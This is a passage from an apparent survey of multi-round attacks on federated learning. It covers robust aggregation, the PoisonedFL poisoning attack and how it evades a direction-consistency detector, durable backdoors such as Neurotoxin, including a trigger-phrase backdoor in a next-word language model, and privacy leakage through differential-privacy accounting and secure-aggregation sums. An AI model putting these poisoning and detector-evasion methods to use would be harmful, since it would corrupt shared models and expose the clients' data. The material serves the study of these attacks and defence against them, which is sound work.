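Here $\tau$ is the largest distance allowed from the previous result. Suppose four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.05, and an attacker sends −100. Ordinary clipping with a limit of 1.5 turns −100 into −1.5, and the average of all five values is 0.54. If the previous result was 1.0 and $\tau$ is 0.5, centred clipping turns −100 into 0.5, and the average is 0.94.

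Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, usually including five attackers. Momentum generally helped every aggregation rule, and centred clipping with momentum did best in almost all the tests. Against Baruch and colleagues' attack, which hides small shifts within the normal variation among honest clients' updates, this combination came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers. Without momentum, even centred clipping lost a lot of accuracy.

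Their guarantee covers at most 10% malicious clients, although the experiments used 20% or more. It assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution and that the same clients are malicious throughout. If different clients can be malicious in each round, the error floor applies to every method, even those with a memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, which hospitals can easily do. Registration would help Gboard much less, because its phones train too rarely to build up a history.

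Attackers can also use information from earlier rounds. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) shows how to redesign existing attacks to get around centred clipping. The server sends clients the momentum term it uses as its reference point, so attackers can aim their updates relative to it.

### An attack that keeps its direction

Many attacks lose most of their effect over repeated rounds because they keep changing direction. Xie and colleagues measured this in their 2024 paper on multi-round consistency, using 240 fake clients and 1,200 genuine ones. They counted how often a fake client's push on a parameter reversed from one round to the next while a server using the trimmed mean trained a digit classifier. In Fang and colleagues' attack, about 10% of the pushes reversed each round for nearly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. Later, more than 40% reversed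 each round, and the model recovered. In Cao and Gong's attack, which pulls the model towards a useless one, more than 35% reversed in every round.

In the simple model, an attacker who pushes by 0.01 in the same direction every round produces a displacement of 10 after 1,000 rounds. If each push has a 10% chance of reversing the one before, the typical displacement falls to about 0.95, and with a 40% chance it falls to about 0.39.

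Xie and colleagues' own attack, PoisonedFL, picks a direction for each parameter at random, up or down, and keeps it for the whole of training. It works because moving a model far enough in almost any random direction ruins it. The attacker doesn't need any real data or any knowledge of the server's defence. In round $t$, every fake client sends

$$\Delta^t = \lambda_t\,(v_t \odot s)$$

where $s$ is the fixed list of directions (+1 or −1), $v_t$ sets the relative size of the push on each parameter, $\lambda_t$ sets the overall size, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

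The attacker adjusts both sizes so that the server doesn't reject the update. To choose $v_t$, it takes the latest change in the shared model, subtracts an estimate of the fake clients' part, and copies the relative sizes of what remains, which makes the fake updates resemble honest ones. The attacker sets $\lambda_t$ to a multiple of the length of the latest change, starting at eight times. Under plain averaging, fake clients make up a sixth of an average round, so they alone move the model by 8/6 (1.33) times the previous change, and the steps can keep growing.

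The attacker also tests whether its updates are getting through by counting how many parameters have moved in the chosen direction over the past 50 rounds. If the server has filtered out every fake update, about half should match by chance. In a model with a million parameters, that is 500,000, and the count would exceed about 501,200 by chance less than 1% of the time. If the count is below that threshold, the attacker cuts the multiple by 30% and tries again with smaller updates.

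The table gives the final error rates on handwritten digits, where random guessing would give an error rate of 90%. Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that averages several selected updates instead of using one.

| Server's rule | No attack | Fang and colleagues' attack | Cao and Gong's attack | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.7% | 8.4% | 8.7% | 86.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 88.7% |
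| Multi-Krum | 2.1% | 6.0% | 2.8% | 75.3% |
| Norm clipping | 2.3% | 5.5% | 31.0% | 90.3% |
| FLTrust | 3.4% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 88.7% |

Fang and colleagues' attack did worse than PoisonedFL, even though Xie and colleagues let it see every honest update. Across all five datasets, PoisonedFL made the model about as inaccurate as random guessing, or worse, in 29 of 45 combinations of dataset and aggregation rule. It was weaker on shopping records, where FLAME, a defence that groups similar updates, clips them and adds noise, kept the error to 28%, compared with 12% without an attack.

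A server might look for clients that never change direction. Xie and colleagues built such a detector, and it identified the fake clients accurately at first. They then had each fake client reverse a random 8% or so of its directions in each round and make those pushes tiny. The detector stopped working, but the attack remained almost as effective. About 92% of the pushes on any parameter still go in the chosen direction, so in the simple model the displacement is 9.2 instead of 10. They also tried shrinking the total change in the model since the start of training, but the error stayed high because shrinking the change doesn't alter its direction.

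These results are the best evidence that small effects can add up over rounds despite a defence, but they depend on many fake clients. On CIFAR-10, fake clients equal to 5% of the genuine ones defeated every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME, but for Gboard even 5% would mean almost 1.8 million fake phones. Xie and colleagues also acknowledge that the attack is harder to mount in a federation of verified institutions.

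### Backdoors after the attacker leaves

A backdoor must survive until the model is released, but the phone that plants it may never train again. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) explain why backdoors usually fade. Suppose a backdoor depends on raising one weight. If honest clients also use that weight, any later round may push it back down, so the backdoor's chance of surviving shrinks with every round.

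They trained a next-word predictor on Reddit comments, using 8,000 devices, ten of which took part in each round. In their weakest attack on this task, 40 of as many as 22,000 updates were malicious, and the server clipped every update. The attacker wanted the model to complete phrases such as "people in Athens are" with an insult. After an ordinary attack ended, the backdoor's success rate fell below 50% in 11 rounds and to zero in 24.

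Neurotoxin makes a backdoor last longer by avoiding the weights that honest clients change most. The attacker finds the small percentage of entries with the largest values in the previous round's combined gradient and leaves those weights alone. This works because a few weights usually account for most of a gradient's length. In the simple model, the attacker moves from weights where 90% of a push survives to weights where much more does. Neurotoxin's backdoor stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. It could also use a single word as its trigger, which earlier attacks couldn't do because honest updates almost always overwrote the change to that word's embedding.

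*Chameleon* (2023) argues that every backdoor must eventually disappear once the attacker leaves, because neural networks forget tasks they are no longer trained on. Honest clients can accidentally delay this. For example, if an attacker wants the model to label certain cars as birds, honest clients' pictures of birds can reinforce the backdoor, provided the model represents the birds and the poisoned cars similarly. The paper's attack therefore trains the model to make these representations more similar.

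Other attacks are designed to make the backdoor itself harder to overwrite. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, train it on many combinations of the trigger's parts. On German traffic signs, their success rate 120 rounds after the attack was more than 50% above the baseline. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) measured backdoors 600 rounds after an attack ended, twice as long as the attack had lasted. When the attacker had taken part persistently, the backdoor still worked more than half the time in half of the scenarios. The choice of target also mattered, since passing ships off as planes is easier than passing horses off as cars.

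*SPA* (2025) reports the longest-lasting backdoor. Three malicious clients out of 100 could attack only between rounds 2,000 and 2,100, and only when the server selected them. Their backdoor then worked more than 90% of the time for over 900 rounds. Neurotoxin and Chameleon faded quickly in the same test, so an attack that lasts in its original paper's experiments may not last under other conditions.

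In *SPA*, the attacker searches for a small change to the picture that already pushes the current model towards the wrong answer, then trains the model to respond to it more strongly, instead of using a fixed trigger such as a white square. Such a trigger is partly an evasion attack, and honest training may preserve it because the weakness predates the attack. To separate the effect of evasion from that of poisoning, researchers would need to test the same trigger on an unpoisoned model. The only rival attack that lasted about as long, A3FL, also optimises its trigger. So does the attack in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), which stayed effective against FLAME after the malicious clients left at round 400, while Neurotoxin's backdoor declined. *SPA* also started its attack late in training, when honest updates overwrite less.

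### A backdoor in surveillance video

*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) shows even more clearly why a comparison with an unpoisoned model is needed. Four simulated agencies trained a model to detect crimes and accidents in surveillance video. One of them, which held 38% of the training videos, taught the model to treat incidents in poor light as normal. It changed only the weights that training had updated least, much as in Neurotoxin. The researchers compared continuous attacks with sparse ones, in which the agency sent malicious updates intermittently.

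Kaur and colleagues argue that sparse attacks are harder to notice than continuous ones and fade more slowly. The evidence for the first claim is good. With FedAvg, sparse attacks lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on average, and continuous ones by 7.5. The evidence for the second is mixed. In the one setting they cite, a sparse backdoor took 250 rounds to fall below 25% for good, and a continuous one took 53. Averaged over all five settings, the sparse backdoor lasted longer with FedAvg (120 rounds against 82) but faded slightly sooner with FedProx (119 against 136), a variant that keeps clients' models closer to the shared one.

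They also conclude that honest training alone can't remove these backdoors, because the model still missed more than 25% of dark incidents in hundreds of later rounds. An unpoisoned model would also miss some dark incidents, and without knowing how many, we can't tell how much of that 25% comes from the attack. The strong effect faded quickly, and in every setting the model missed at least half of the dark incidents in at most ten of the rounds after the attack ended.

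### When fading helps

A backdoor that fades in 24 rounds is still dangerous if the attacker plants it in the last five. An attacker with a few phones can't choose those rounds, because the server picks clients at random and the attacker may not know when training will end. A dishonest hospital that takes part in every round can renew the backdoor until training stops. The risk to the other hospitals then depends on how strong the backdoor gets while honest updates counteract it.

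A server that has trusted devices can end training with rounds that use only those devices. Zhang and colleagues say that a little retraining was enough to erase earlier backdoors, and they designed Neurotoxin partly to survive such retraining. Without trusted devices, extra rounds also give attackers more chances to attack. *DROP* (2025) compared defences over 200 rounds and found that some, including FLAME, suppressed a backdoor at first and then weakened. Since training might stop at any round, a defence that works only in the early rounds offers little protection.

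### Why privacy loss adds up

Later training can weaken a backdoor, but each new round can only add to the information a server has gathered about a client.

Noise hides less about the data when an attacker can observe many rounds. Suppose some fact about a hospital's data adds 1 to a measurement the server can make every round, and the hospital's noise has a standard deviation of 10. One measurement reveals almost nothing. The average of $T$ measurements has noise with a standard deviation of $10/\sqrt{T}$, which is 1 after 100 rounds and 0.2 after 2,500. The server can't simply average the updates, because the model changes between rounds, but it can score how well each update fits the guess that a certain patient is in the data and add up the scores.

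Differential privacy accounts for this directly. In the zero-concentrated version that Google uses for many Gboard models, the privacy costs $\rho$ of separate rounds add up. A cost of 0.001 per round for 1,000 rounds gives

$$\rho = 1000 \times 0.001 = 1$$

The two bell curves compared earlier for Gboard have centres $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations apart, which is 0.045 after one round and 1.41 after 1,000. An attacker who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate can detect a participating client at most 1.1% of the time after one round, but up to 18% after 1,000.

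Adding up $\varepsilon$ instead of $\rho$ makes the privacy loss look far worse. With $\delta = 10^{-10}$, one such round has an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.30, and a thousand of them would add up to about 300. Converting the total $\rho$ of 1 gives an $\varepsilon$ of 10.6. The totals differ because chance errors in different rounds partly cancel, so the attacker's evidence grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

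A client's privacy loss grows only in the rounds in which it takes part. In this example, a phone that trains twice has a total privacy loss of 0.002, while a hospital that trains in all 1,000 rounds has a total of 1.

Testing a defence on one update at a time misses this accumulation. In *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, Ren and Zhang (2026) mention that researchers have extended gradient inversion to leakage accumulated over several rounds. They propose adding noise only at right angles to the true gradient, so that it disturbs training less. But their safety condition covers only what an attacker can recover from a single altered gradient, so it sets no limit on what an attacker can recover by combining many.

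### Subtracting one secure sum from another

Secure aggregation hides individual updates within each round, but a server can compare the totals of different rounds. Suppose three clients have the values 7, 12 and 5. In one round all three take part, and the server learns that the sum is 24. In the next round the third client is offline, and the sum is 19. If the values haven't changed, the server can work out that the third client's value is 5 without breaking the cryptography.

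So, Güler and colleagues (2021), in *Securing Secure Aggregation*, show that the server doesn't need two nearly identical groups. If the first and second clients take part in one round, the second and third in another, and the first and third in another, the sums are 19, 17 and 12. The first client's value is then

$$\frac{19 + 12 - 17}{2} = 7$$

and the other two follow from it. In general, each round gives the server one equation, and it needs about as many independent equations as there are clients. So and colleagues prove that if the server picks a fixed share of the clients at random each time, it can very probably work out every client's model after about as many rounds as there are clients.

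This assumes that each client's model stays the same from round to round, which the paper calls the worst case. The assumption is roughly true near the end of training, when the models change little. A server could also keep the models more stable by repeatedly sending out the same shared model, though that would break the protocol. When clients' models change, every round adds new unknowns, and the server gets estimates instead of exact values.

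A federation is most exposed when it has a few dozen clients and half of them join each round. If every hospital takes part every time, the server gets the same equation each round and learns something new only when one drops out. In Gboard's training run, 3,000 sums were too few to determine the updates of millions of phones, and two random groups of 6,500 phones would almost never differ by just one.

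So and colleagues address this by choosing clients in fixed batches. If four clients always join or stay out together, no combination of sums can reveal anything more detailed than the total for those four. In tests on digits and CIFAR-10, the model was almost as accurate as with random selection. Larger batches protect clients better but slow training, because one missing phone keeps its whole batch out. If each phone is available 90% of the time, a batch of four is complete only 66% of the time.
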